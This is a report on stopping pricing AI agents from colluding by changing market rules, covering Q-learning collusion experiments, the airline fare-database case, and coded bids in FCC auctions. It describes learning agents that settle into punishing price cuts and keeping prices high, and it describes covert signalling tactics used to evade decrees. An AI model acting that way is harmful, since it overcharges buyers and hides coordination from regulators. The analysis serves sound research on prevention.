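# Changing the Rules of Interaction, Rather Than Training the Agents, to Prevent Harmful Coordination Among AI Agents

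## How coordination holds together, and what a rule can change

Harmful coordination among AI agents occurs when software agents that set prices, bid or trade settle into behaviour that profits their owners at the expense of the people they deal with. For example, they may keep prices high when selling or bids low when buying. Much of the research concerns online retail, where such software spread early. By 2015 algorithms helped set prices for roughly a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon, and by 2018 the average price there reportedly changed every ten minutes, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025).

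Tacit collusion is older than software. It is coordination on outcomes that harm others, which the parties keep up by watching and reacting to each other, without an agreement. Suppose two coffee stands outside a railway station both charge €3 a cup, and each owner can read the other's price board. If the owners thought only about today, competition would bring the price down to €2.50, where neither could gain by changing their own price in a single round. This is the competitive benchmark (economists call it the one-shot Nash price), and any price above it is supracompetitive. Either owner could take most of tomorrow's morning trade by charging €2.80, but neither does, because the other would see the new price by nine o'clock and charge €2.50 for the rest of the month. The owners have never discussed prices; if they had met and agreed on €3, the collusion would be explicit.

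That difference matters in law. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) describes collusion as a joint strategy that firms stabilise by monitoring one another and punishing whoever deviates. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements rather than the strategy itself, and the coffee sellers have no agreement. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, gave the practical reason in a 1988 appeals ruling: it is "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy for 'interdependent' pricing". A court can hardly order a seller to ignore a nearby competitor's price when setting its own.

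Someone who wants cheaper coffee can still try to change either the agents or the rules they operate under. An agent-level measure changes the agent itself, which for a pricing program means its training, instructions or objective. An environment rule binds every participant in a market or platform, whoever built or trained it. For example, the station's landlord could allow price changes only on Mondays, or make both stands take down their boards. Environment rules are attractive when the agents come from many firms, because nobody has to inspect or retrain them. Whether a given rule works depends on what was keeping the price high.

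### An experiment with learning programs

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration that software can arrive at such an arrangement unaided. It used programs far simpler than today's language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model that reads and writes text. Because the programs were so simple, the experimenters could look up what each one would do in every possible situation, which nobody can do with a human manager.

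The programs ran on Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and usually picks the highest. The estimates sit in a table, with a row for every situation the program can meet and a column for every action it can take. In each period the program

1. finds the row for the present situation;
2. takes the action with the highest estimate in that row or, some of the time, a random action, so that it keeps gathering experience;
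3. records the profit it made and the situation that followed;
4. adjusts the one cell it has just used.

The adjustment is a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the next period. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.9, the old estimate is 80, the profit is 10 and the best estimate in the next row is 90. The bracket equals 91, and the cell moves from 80 to 81.65. Learning is slow because each period changes only one cell.

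In the main version of the experiment, two such programs sold similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same time. Each could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive benchmark to just above the monopoly price. The "situation" was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each program's table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The programs were given no information about demand and could not send messages. They priced at random at first, then the share of random choices fell towards zero. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and counted a session as finished once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

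The collusion index measures how much profit the agents earned above the competitive benchmark, as a share of the extra profit that joint monopoly would bring, so 0% is competitive and 100% is monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the index lay between 70% and 90%. It averaged 85% in the setting examined most closely.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a program that has learned badly may also overcharge. Economists' definition also requires a reward-punishment scheme, in which rivals answer a price cut with cuts of their own and then return to high prices. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of programs that had settled down, forced one to undercut for a single period, and then let both go back to their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price immediately. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it dropped to about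 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs went below the price of that cut before recovering. This is hard to explain except as punishment, because a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away from it.

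The scheme needs programs that remember past prices and put enough weight on the future, and the experiments also tested what happens without each condition. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot respond to a price cut, and they priced close to the competitive benchmark. Programs that put little weight on the future priced close to it too. At δ = 0.35 the index was 16%, and the coarseness of the price grid could account for up to 12 of those points. Adding sellers lowered the index less, to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

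How much this carries over to real markets has been disputed ever since. The programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to converge, which at a few minutes per period means years of live trading. Bichler and colleagues add that there is little evidence that Q-learning is especially important or widespread in actual pricing, and they cite work by Abada and co-authors in which the collusion vanished once the programs explored enough. The experiment is best read as an existence proof that a reward-punishment scheme can arise from just profit-seeking and a view of the other side's last price.

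Another result of the experiment matters for agent-level measures. When the experimenters split up trained pairs and gave each program a new partner, the index fell from 85% to about 20%. It then rose to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a replica of the market, which would be a real advantage over cross-examining managers. But much of the coordination depended on which programs were paired, so an inspector who tests one program without its trained partner may see much less coordination than the original pair showed.

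### How long undercutting has to pay

A little algebra shows what such a scheme depends on. Let a seller's profit per period be C while both sellers keep prices high, D while it undercuts a rival that has not yet reacted, and N after cooperation has broken down. Profit in the next period counts δ times as much as profit now. Suppose the rival reacts after k periods and cooperation then breaks down permanently.

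A seller who sticks to the high price earns C in every period, worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A seller who undercuts earns D for k periods and N ever after, worth [(1 − δ^k)D + δ^k N]/(1 − δ). Sticking is at least as good when

C ≥ (1 − δ^k)D + δ^k N,

and rearranging gives the condition for collusion to last:

δ^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With C = 10, D = 16 and N = 6 for the coffee stands, the right-hand side is 6/10, or 0.6. If the rival reacts after one period, δ must be at least 0.6. If the reaction takes three periods, δ must be at least the cube root of 0.6, about 0.84. A permanent breakdown is a crude assumption, since the Q-learning programs never showed one, but it has little effect on the result. A price war of six periods at N, followed by a return to C, raises the requirement for k = 1 only from 0.60 to 0.61.

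Slowing the market down does therefore work against collusion in principle, but the delay would have to be very long, because businesses are patient over calendar time. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a profit one year away is worth about 0.91 of the same profit today. If the landlord let the stands change their prices only once a year, on 1 January, that 0.91 would still be well above the 0.6 threshold for collusion. Undercutting would have to go unanswered for a little over five years before it paid. More sellers would shorten the necessary delay, but not to anything practical. With ten identical sellers, where whoever undercuts takes the whole market and competition drives profit to zero, the threshold is 0.9, and the necessary delay is still more than a year.

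Delay alone is a weak tool against collusion between lasting rivals, but it becomes a strong one when partners change often. Suppose that each week there is a one-in-ten chance that a stranger who knows nothing of the past takes over the other stand. Any punishment the undercutter had coming disappears with the old owner, so it becomes 10% less likely with each week of delay. Five weeks of unanswered undercutting are then enough to make undercutting worthwhile, because the chance that the old owner is still there is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. The Q-learning results are at least consistent with this. Random entry and exit by one seller, with stays averaging 1,000 periods or more, hindered collusion more than any other change to the market that Calvano and colleagues tried. It brought the index below 60% and made undercutting profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

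The condition also draws too sharp a line, because it implies that collusion can last only above the threshold. Calvano and colleagues put that threshold at a δ of about 0.4 for their own market, under permanent punishment, but the index began to fall well before δ dropped that low. A rule that leaves a market above the threshold may therefore still lower the price somewhat.

Software complicates the matter of speed further, because pricing programs can respond to each other almost instantly while their owners revise them only occasionally. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) models two sellers in this situation. Suppose that seller A's program always charges the competitive price. Seller B does better to install a program that copies A's price than one that also always charges the competitive price. B loses no profit at first, and when A can next revise its program, A sees that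 B would match a high price at once, and so switches to one. With only two possible prices and standard profit functions, monopoly pricing was the sole outcome. With more prices, both sellers still always earned more than the competitive profit, provided that their strategies ignored the longer history. Without that restriction, sustained conflict also became possible. Even so, the argument suggests that a limit on price changes does more if it slows pricing to the pace at which owners revise their software, since B's offer to match a high price is credible only because B's program reacts faster than its owner can revise it.

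### When sellers see only a noisy price

All of this assumes that a seller who undercuts is always found out eventually. But sellers often see only a market price, which moves for many reasons, and then it is unclear whether slowing things down hurts or helps collusion.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes three changes that people tend to treat as one: a lower interest rate, a shorter time during which actions stay fixed, and a shorter lag before information is released. If the partners observe each other's actions perfectly, all three are equivalent. If they see only imperfect signs of each other's effort, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but at low interest rates the other two changes harm it, so releasing information later can help partners cooperate.

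Delaying information can help partners keep cooperating because the results then arrive all at once. For example, two partners might learn the results of thirteen weeks' work only at the end of the quarter, and break up only if all thirteen weeks look bad. The threat of a breakup then applies to every week. Honest partners will almost never have thirteen bad weeks by chance, so they will almost never break up by mistake. If they saw the results weekly, they would know after one good week that they wouldn't break up that quarter, and they could slack until the next one began.

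In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) modeled two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to produce. Neither sees the other's output, only a market price that depends on the total plus random noise. They proved that collusion is impossible when three conditions hold together: noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events; firms can respond to it quickly; and the price reflects only total supply, so it can't be used to tell which firm overproduced.

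Their argument depends on false alarms. At the end of each period, the firms compare the price with a cutoff and start a price war if it has fallen below. Shortening the period proportionally reduces the gain from cheating within it, so a milder deterrent is enough. But prices over a short period are mostly noise, and the chance of a false alarm shrinks only roughly with the square root of the period's length. If the period is cut to a hundredth of its length, the risk per period falls to about a tenth, but there are a hundred times as many periods, so the firms start about ten times as many groundless price wars a year. As the period approaches zero, these wars wipe out all the gains from collusion. Waiting for better evidence doesn't solve the problem, because each firm would exploit the delay.

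At a discount rate of 10% a year, splitting the monopoly profit would earn each firm in the numerical example 12.5% more than competing. If the firms moved 100 times a year, no scheme could raise that gain above 1.5%. Very slow moves also hindered collusion, because a firm that cheated could profit for a long time before the others could react. Collusion was most profitable at a pace in between. A regulator who slowed such a market down from a very fast pace would therefore make collusion easier.

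A real cartel seems to have learned this from experience. The producers of lysine, an amino acid, first set a target price, but the price fell. The European firms blamed the American producer ADM, whose representative replied that many others could be blamed too. As Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount, the cartel then had its trade association collect every firm's output once a month, and a firm that had sold more than its allotment was supposed to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs. These figures came more slowly than prices, but they showed each firm's output.

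The impossibility result fits markets with private deals and one common price, such as bulk chemicals. It gives little protection in online retail markets full of AI agents. A seller on Amazon can retrieve any product's current and past prices with a simple query, so nobody has to infer a price cut from noisy signals, and the simple condition applies. When players can see each other's actions clearly, reacting faster helps them cooperate. In a 2012 laboratory experiment by Friedman and Oprea, people played a game of cooperation and betrayal. The median cooperation rate was 90% among those who could adjust their choices almost continuously, and close to zero among those who could choose only once.

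### Where the four levers act

A market's rule-maker can adjust roughly four things: how often participants may act, what they see of one another, how the market clears trades, and which channels they can use. Changing how often participants may act changes how long one can undercut the others before they respond. This has the problems already described. When rivals are patient, the delay is too short to prevent coordination, and when they are poorly informed, it is unclear whether the change would weaken coordination or strengthen it.

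Limiting disclosure can change k much more than making everybody wait until Monday, because a seller who never learns of a price cut cannot respond to it, which makes k infinite. Programs that cannot see each other's prices sometimes still end up with high prices, through a different mechanism. The effect of a rule also depends heavily on what sellers can still see. The lysine producers failed to coordinate when they had only a noisy overall price, and then set up a system that gave them each firm's figures a month late. A rule that leaves sellers with such figures gives them the same information that system provided, while a rule that leaves only the noisy price puts them back in the producers' earlier position.

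Clearing rules decide who gets the trade when one seller is cheaper, so they change the profits in the condition. Fiercer competition can make collusion easier. Suppose that a platform sends every customer to the cheapest seller, which raises D from 16 to 20, but that competition after a breakdown also becomes fiercer and N falls from 6 to 0. The threshold falls to 10/20, or 0.5, because the punishment for undercutting has grown by more than the temptation. The Q-learning experiment also gives little reason to expect fiercer competition to help, since the index stayed above 77% even when products were perfect substitutes. To make collusion harder, a clearing rule would have to raise the profit from undercutting without lowering the profit after a breakdown. With D at 26 and N still at 6, the threshold would be 0.8, and the delay needed at 10% a year would drop from over five years to a little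 over two.

The condition specifies when a high price can last once both sellers are charging it. It doesn't cover how they reach that price, so communication channels don't appear in it. A standard result in the theory of repeated games is that many outcomes can last among patient players, usually including the competitive price. The sellers still have to settle on the same outcome, and talking is a good way to do that.

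Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019), in *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, tested the effects of speed and communication in one laboratory experiment. Paired participants at Tilburg University repeatedly chose whether to produce three units or four and saw only a noisy price, which missed its expected value by at least one unit 44% of the time. Depending on the group, they could change their output every period, every second period or every third. With the parameters used, theory predicted that collusion could last only at the middle speed. The results without communication did not support this prediction. People chose the collusive output 28%, 24% and 23% of the time, from fastest to slowest, and the differences were not significant. When pairs could chat before the game began, collusion rose sharply at every speed, and only then was it significantly more common at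 the middle speed than at the others. Bigoni and colleagues judged the effect of speed to be "only of second order importance" compared with that of communication.

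## Airline fares: removing a channel for announcing future prices

In the late 1980s the largest American airlines shared a database of fares, which they could use to discuss prices they had not yet charged. This was similar to the chat that greatly increased collusion in Bigoni and colleagues' experiment. In the 1990s the government closed the part of the database used to discuss future prices, but left the airlines free to watch and match each other's current fares. Few real markets come so close to testing the effect of a communication channel on its own.

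### How a fare database carried a negotiation

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company, or ATP, belonged to a group of airlines. It collected fares from virtually every domestic carrier and passed them to the computer reservation systems that travel agents used to book tickets. Every weekday the airlines sent in their changes, and ATP distributed them to the reservation systems and to the other airlines. Three parts of a fare record became the centre of the case, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992), in which the government explained its allegations:

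- the first ticket date, a future day on which the fare was due to go on sale;
- the last ticket date, a future day on which the fare was due to come off sale;
- the footnote code, a label such as "A" or "32" for the note that held these dates. An airline could put the same code on fares for unrelated routes.

The dates were not binding, so an airline could file a fare to go on sale in two weeks, postpone it, and withdraw it without ever selling a ticket at that price.

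Airlines also got much more out of the database than travel agents did. Travel agents could look up only one route at a time and never saw the footnote codes. The airlines ran programs that sorted each day's changes across all routes, so an analyst could quickly see when a rival had put the same code on a fare increase in Ohio and a discount in Texas.

Without such help, coordination would have been hard. Each airline tends to want high fares on routes to and from its hub, the airport where it gathers connecting passengers, and may prefer lower fares elsewhere. There were thousands of routes, and fares changed constantly. Punishment was also hard, because a punitive fare cut looks like any other, and a third airline may respond with cuts of its own.

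In the government's account, a fare increase typically went like this:

1. One airline filed higher fares on a set of routes, with a first ticket date two weeks away. It put a last ticket date on the fares they would replace, and one footnote code on the whole set.
2. Rivals replied through their own filings. The same fares with the same date meant yes. Different fares, or a different set of routes, amounted to a counterproposal.
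3. While anyone still disagreed, the airlines postponed the date. A Continental employee explained that the new fares could be "delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers.
4. If one airline held out, others might file low fares on routes that mattered to it, and offer to remove them once it agreed.
5. When all the significant competitors had filed the same fares with the same date, the increase took effect on that day. Until then everyone went on selling at the old price.

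Airlines could eliminate discounts in much the same way, using last ticket dates instead of first ticket dates. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes one such exchange from April 1989. American was offering discount fares on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, both American hubs. Delta had empty seats on that route and offered the discount on all its flights. American then made three filings. It matched Delta's discount on all its own Dallas–Chicago flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It filed the discount again, restricted to two flights, with a first ticket date in the future. It also filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same footnote code and last ticket date as the first filing.

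Together, the filings amounted to an offer from American to withdraw its Dallas–Atlanta discount if Delta limited its own discount on Dallas–Chicago. A pricing employee at Delta noticed the matching amounts and footnotes and called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta replaced its discount with one restricted to two flights. American then removed the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the date was there to inform passengers. For many travellers, the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138.

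Ticket dates let the airlines find a fare they would all accept without losing passengers in the process. An airline that raises a current fare loses passengers until the others follow, and they may never follow. If it instead announces a fare that goes on sale in two weeks, it can see whether the others match it and withdraw it if they don't. The airlines didn't need the dates to catch each other cutting fares, since everyone could see current fares anyway. The delay before a rival reacted, which is part of the condition for lasting collusion, was therefore already short.

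### The complaint and the settlements

After a three-year investigation, the government sued ATP and eight airlines (Alaska, American, Continental, Delta, Northwest, TWA, United and USAir) on 21 December 1992. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines* (1992), the complaint made two charges. The first was that the airlines had agreed to raise particular fares and end particular discounts between April 1988 and May 1990. The second was that they had jointly run the database in a way that made coordination unnecessarily easy. The second charge did not require proof that any particular set of messages had led to an agreement.

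The airlines could do all this without their managers meeting, so the government needed an argument for calling it an agreement. Baker (1996), an economist who had worked on the government's side, gave one in a speech. Courts have no workable remedy for mere price matching, as Breyer had pointed out, so the test in antitrust law is whether there was a process of negotiation and exchanged assurances, which a court can forbid.

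Baker gave three reasons for thinking that the airlines had gone through that process. They exchanged many messages and understood them as messages. The resulting deals linked routes that were unrelated in cost or demand, which is hard to explain as one airline simply following another's lead. And the business reasons the airlines offered were weak. By this reasoning, the government could count roughly fifty separate agreements. It never had to prove them because every defendant settled without admitting anything. American continued to insist that its practices were legal.

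The government's estimates of the harm vary. The Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* reported up to $1.9 billion for 1988 to 1992, while MLex's *US DOJ reaches antitrust settlement with United, American, Alaska airlines* (1994), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement, reported over $1 billion. The domestic industry took in about $40 billion a year, so even the higher estimate is about 1% of what passengers paid. The effect could be much larger on particular routes, as the Dallas–Chicago fares show. A government expert examined 29 of the 400 routes covered by one agreement and estimated that passengers on those 29 had overpaid by at least $11 million.

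A study by Morrison and Winston at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, independently estimated the cost of airlines following each other's price increases at $356 million a year during the 1980s. Baker was hardly neutral, but raised a sound objection that the method would miss much of what the government had alleged. Morrison and Winston looked for cases where one airline's average fare in one quarter affected its rivals' fares in the next, but most of the negotiations began and ended within a quarter and used fares that hardly anyone bought.

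United and USAir settled on the day the government filed suit, agreeing to a consent decree, which is a court-approved settlement that binds the defendants to stated rules of conduct. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *US v. Airline Tariff Pub. Co* (1993) records over 700 public comments, the overwhelming majority of them against the decree. The court still approved it on 1 November 1993, because it only had to decide whether the decree was within the reach of the public interest, even if a better remedy might have existed. The other six airlines and ATP agreed to nearly identical terms in March 1994, and their decree became final that August.

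### What the decrees banned

The Los Angeles Times reported that the airlines had agreed to change their practices "permanently". In fact the 1994 decree ran for ten years. Apart from a general ban on fixing fares, it barred the airlines from

- publishing first ticket dates at all, or last ticket dates outside a few exceptions;
- publishing other information about planned fares, for example by negotiating an increase through press releases;
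- showing other airlines the labels they used to group fares, or publishing empty or duplicate footnotes;
- filing a fare intended only to tell rivals about a planned change;
- hiding messages in fare codes, for example by inserting the letters that identify a rival. Bidders in some auctions have hidden signals in their bids in much the same way.

The fourth ban targeted an obvious substitute for first ticket dates. An airline could keep its $200 fare on sale and also file an otherwise identical fare at $220. Passengers would have no reason to buy the $220 ticket, but every rival would see it.

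The decree also barred ATP from distributing a fare with a first ticket date, showing airlines a change before sending it to the reservation systems, or sending out changes more often than at least one of those systems updated. These restrictions were an environment rule in the full sense because they applied to every airline that used the database, including those the government had never sued. The bans on the airlines covered only the eight defendants. A carrier outside the case could still put a last ticket date on a sale fare, so the 1994 decree had to include an exception that let the defendants match it.

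The airlines could still legally announce the end of a sale if they also advertised it to the public, and say in general terms that rising costs would push fares up. They could still sell tickets in summer for travel in winter, consider all public information about each other's fares, and offer any fare on any route.

American wanted to know how far these freedoms went, and in January 1994 its lawyer sent the department a list of examples. In one, airline A raises its fares by 10% at noon on a Friday, and airline B raises its own by 5% on Saturday. On Sunday both withdraw their increases. The next Friday A files a 5% increase, B matches it on Saturday, and the new fares stay in place. In another example, A offers a $101 fare on a route important to B, and B responds with $101 fares on that route and on one important to A. B withdraws its fares after a day, and A then withdraws its own.

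These are the same kinds of exchange as before, a counteroffer in the first case and a retaliation in the second. The Department of Justice replied that the decree prohibited neither, even if the weekend increases became a regular pattern. It reasoned that the fares were more than messages, because passengers could buy them and an airline that raised its prices on Friday risked losing sales for at least 24 hours.

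The decree therefore meant that an airline could lose sales by proposing a fare increase, but airlines could limit the loss by choosing when to propose it. Tom Parsons, who edited a magazine about cheap fares, told the Los Angeles Times that airlines were filing increases at the weekend, when business was very slow, and dropping them by Monday if no other airline had followed. Parsons wanted a ban on weekend increases. This seems sensible, because airlines would have lost more sales when a proposal failed but would still have been free to set weekday fares. But the department had already promised not to challenge the practice under the decree.

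### Did the dates help travellers?

The airlines argued that ticket dates served customers, since a passenger who knew that a fare would end on Friday could buy on Thursday. The government's main answer was that the dates were wrong 54% of the time on average. In 28% of cases a fare was still on sale fifteen or more days after its last ticket date, and in 13% the airline had withdrawn it early.

Travel agents and consumer advocates had feared that passengers would miss sales without the dates. By the time the other six airlines settled, they had been following the new rules for more than a year. Thomas Nulty, who ran a travel agency, told the Los Angeles Times that the fear was "totally unwarranted" because airlines were advertising their sales and customers were adapting well. This time the public comment period drew only one letter.

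The comment came from Michael London, an air traveller and airline shareholder in Texas. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), a notice published that June, prints it with the government's reply. London's travel agent used to search the system for reduced fares that would go on sale later, so that London could plan a trip around them. The department answered that airlines could still charge less for travel on some days than on others, as long as the tickets were already on sale. It added that future fares had changed so often, and had so often never gone on sale, that they were useless for deciding when to buy.

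That reply is a little too strong, because a date that is right 46% of the time still carries some information, and a traveller with flexible plans might reasonably have used it. Baker made the better argument that advance notice of an increase lets some people buy before it happens, but if the notice is also what allows the airlines to agree on the increase, those buyers would be better off without either the notice or the increase.

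London also asked why the government had sued if it doubted that it could prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The Department of Justice said that it had compelling evidence, but that the history of fare regulation would have complicated a criminal trial. The government had at one time required airlines to file fare changes in advance so that officials could review them. The airlines' pricing practices had grown out of that system, which made criminal intent harder to prove. A platform that designs data fields for AI sellers could, with equally good intentions, also create a channel for coordination.

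### What happened to fares

Miller (2010), *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, tested whether these changes lowered fares. The study divided the industry into segments that the case was more likely and less likely to affect, and compared how outcomes changed in each. This method cancels out anything that affects both groups equally. Simply comparing fares before and after the case would have been of little use, because fuel prices and the state of the economy move fares by far more than the 1% or so at stake.

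Fares fell in response to the investigation. After the settlement they rose again, while the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. Miller also examined multimarket contact, the extent to which the same airlines compete on many routes. Airlines that share many routes have more places to retaliate, as American did in Atlanta, so a strong link between such contact and outcomes is a sign of coordination. This link weakened and then recovered. Miller concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect on airline collusion".

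The order of events suggests that the rule did not work. Fares fell while the government was investigating and rose again after the airlines had accepted a ban on ticket dates. If the dates had kept fares high, the ban should have kept them low. The airlines seem more likely to have been careful while investigators were reading their filings, and less careful afterward. Higher fares and lower ticket sales also fit a return of coordination better than a surge in demand, which would have raised both.

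Something else, such as higher costs, may explain the result if it hit the affected segments harder than the rest. The study also can't show what fares would have been if the investigation had ended without a decree, and they might have risen further. Still, the result doesn't support the expectation that removing a well-documented channel would produce a lasting fall in fares.

Laboratory evidence gives some reason to have expected a larger effect. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (2016) compared sellers who could only announce prices with sellers who could write to each other freely. When sellers differed from one another, announcements led to higher prices, but there was little evidence of coordination. Sellers who could write freely coordinated on high prices in every market structure, and the added effect of writing was largest when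 sellers differed and when there were more of them. Airlines with separate hubs differ a good deal, and footnote codes had made their price announcements more like written messages, so removing the codes should have made coordination harder.

Harstad, Martin and Normann, in *Experimental Tests of Consciously Parallel Behaviour in Oligopoly*, found that non-binding announcements together with price matching were enough to lift margins above the competitive benchmark, though not to the monopoly level. Airlines that had lost their codes could still match prices and make something like an announcement at the weekend. They also had years of experience with how the others respond, which laboratory participants do not have and the decree could not erase.

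### Travel dates, and fares that flash

The government foresaw from the start that airlines could use travel dates to get around the ban. Fare records included these dates, which limit when a passenger may fly, as well as ticket dates. The decrees allowed travel dates because passengers need them, but in its 1992 statement the government warned the airlines against using them to coordinate.

According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004), American published a fare that passengers had to buy further in advance than before, which raised the price for anyone who booked late. But it set the first travel date in the future, so the stricter condition did not apply to current travel. Like the banned purchase date, this travel date let rivals see the increase and decide whether to follow, while American ran much less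 risk of losing passengers in the meantime.

In its statement in Breaking Travel News' *American Settles Consent Decree Dispute*, American called this a technical dispute over a change made in 2002 and admitted no wrongdoing. It paid $3 million, a small fraction of the harm the government had estimated in the original case. The company settled on 6 August 2004, four days before the ten-year decree was due to expire.

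The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Settlement Agreement and Order* (2004) then barred American, for seven years, from using travel dates to start or match a fare increase, or to start or extend a retaliation on another airline's routes. American could still use them for holidays, seasons and special events. A channel that customers also use is hard to close. The court could not ban travel dates outright, so it banned using them for certain purposes, and someone has to infer the purpose from the filings.

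The next allegation came in late 2023, when the government went to court to stop JetBlue from buying Spirit Airlines. Air Freight News' *JetBlue-Spirit trial revives DOJ claim over air-fare collusion*, a reprinted Bloomberg report, describes a practice called "flashing", in which an airline files a fare change in the same database and quickly cancels it. The government said that in February 2020 JetBlue noticed Southwest was cheaper between Boston and Baltimore and flashed a fare to get Southwest to raise its price. In an email that month, JetBlue staff wrote that they would try to "flash American", which was cheaper between Boston and Philadelphia. The government's economist, Gautam Gowrisankaran, testified that an airline filing a lower fare of this kind is telling the other airline to "back off and raise prices".

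JetBlue's pricing manager, Evan Jarashow, denied that the team had meant to send a signal about prices, and could not recall other instances. In an earlier case, he had said that pointing out a price difference "could be a reason" to add a fare and quickly cancel it. The two incidents suggest that some pricing staff still thought of the database as a way to get a competitor's attention, but two incidents in one month at one airline are too few to show how common flashing is.

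No decree covered any of this. The 1994 decree had expired in August 2004, and neither JetBlue nor Southwest had been a defendant. Bloomberg reported that American agreed in 2004 to follow the old terms for another seven years, but the court's order dealt only with travel dates and expired in 2011. By 2020 only the general antitrust laws applied, which again required the government to show an agreement.

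Even in force, the decree might not have prohibited a flashed fare. The department had accepted the weekend increases because each one stayed on sale for at least 24 hours, but the decree set no minimum time. If a passenger could have bought the flashed fare, the airline could have argued that it was a real one. Software sellers could exploit this gap far more easily, because a program that posts a price for ten seconds at four in the morning risks almost no sales, and any other program monitoring the feed will still detect it. A rule modelled on the airline decree would need to set a minimum time for which a price must stay open to buyers before the seller may change it.

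In 2015 the Justice Department began investigating whether the largest carriers were coordinating to limit the number of seats they offered, which keeps fares up without any airline filing an increase. It closed the inquiry in 2017 without bringing a case. Passengers sued separately, and American and Southwest settled.

### Container shipping

European regulators faced a similar problem in container shipping and chose a different rule. Container lines had been announcing general rate increases several weeks ahead, usually giving only the amount to be added per container on a given route, not the full price. The European Commission worried that the lines were using these announcements to test one another's intentions. In July 2016 it accepted commitments from fourteen of them, which ran for three years from that December. The lines agreed to stop announcing increases without a full price.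 Any future price they published had to show the main parts of the total and could appear no more than 31 days before it applied, and they could not then charge more than that price.

The American decree required that a published fare be on sale at once. The European commitments let shipping lines keep announcing future prices, but tried to make the announcements useful to customers, who tend to book in the last few weeks before shipping. A line that announces a high total price at that point may lose bookings to a cheaper one. The binding maximum restrains lines less than it seems to, because a line that announces a high price can still charge less if no other line follows.

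## Auctions: signals in bids, and what bidders are told

Companies bidding for American radio licences in 1996 and 1997 signalled to each other using only the last three digits of their bids, whereas the airlines had needed a database with fields for future dates.

The seller was the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves. It divided the country into 493 numbered markets and offered three mobile phone licences in each, on frequency blocks called D, E and F. All 1,479 licences were on sale at once in an open ascending auction. In each round, companies could bid on several licences, and a new bid typically had to beat the standing one by 5% to 15%. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. The auction closed only when a round passed without a new bid on any licence, which took 276 rounds.

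The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998) sets out the FCC's good reasons for this openness. The technology was new, so companies could learn what a licence might be worth from each other's bids. They could also change their plans as they tried to assemble licences that worked well together. The FCC knew that bidders might collude and relied mainly on antitrust law to stop them.

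### Market 378

Bids often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so a bidder could use the last three digits to identify any market by number at almost no cost. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) reconstructs one exchange from the public record, in which USWest and McLeod both wanted the D licence for Rochester, Minnesota, market 378.

1. Between rounds 52 and 59 the two companies took turns raising the price of Rochester, from $689,000 to $875,000.
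2. In round 59 USWest also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the high bidder since round 24 at $287,000.
3. McLeod took Waterloo back in round 60 for $345,000. In round 62 it bid for Rochester again.
4. In round 64 USWest bid $1,059,000 for Rochester and $62,378 for Marshalltown, Iowa, which McLeod had held at $56,000.
5. McLeod recovered Marshalltown for $69,000 and never bid for Rochester again.

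USWest had added $71,000 to McLeod's bids on these two licences, and it did the same in other Iowa markets. The attacks cost USWest nothing because McLeod outbid it each time. If McLeod had stopped bidding, USWest would have held the high bid on licences it had shown no interest in.

Cramton and Schwartz stress that they are inferring intentions from patterns. The government went further in its case against another bidder, Omnipoint. Omnipoint wanted the licence for Toledo, which was market number 444. It bid $513,444 and $67,444 for two licences that mattered to its rival NextWave, withdrew both bids in the same round, and then bid $512,444 and $66,444. NextWave took the two licences back and stopped bidding for Toledo, although the government said NextWave had been willing to pay more. Omnipoint then stopped bidding for the other two licences.

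### Six bidders out of 153

Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and found 37 bouts of retaliation, with or without a code. Only six of the 153 bidders retaliated regularly, but they won 476 licences, covering about 40% of the spectrum when weighted by population.

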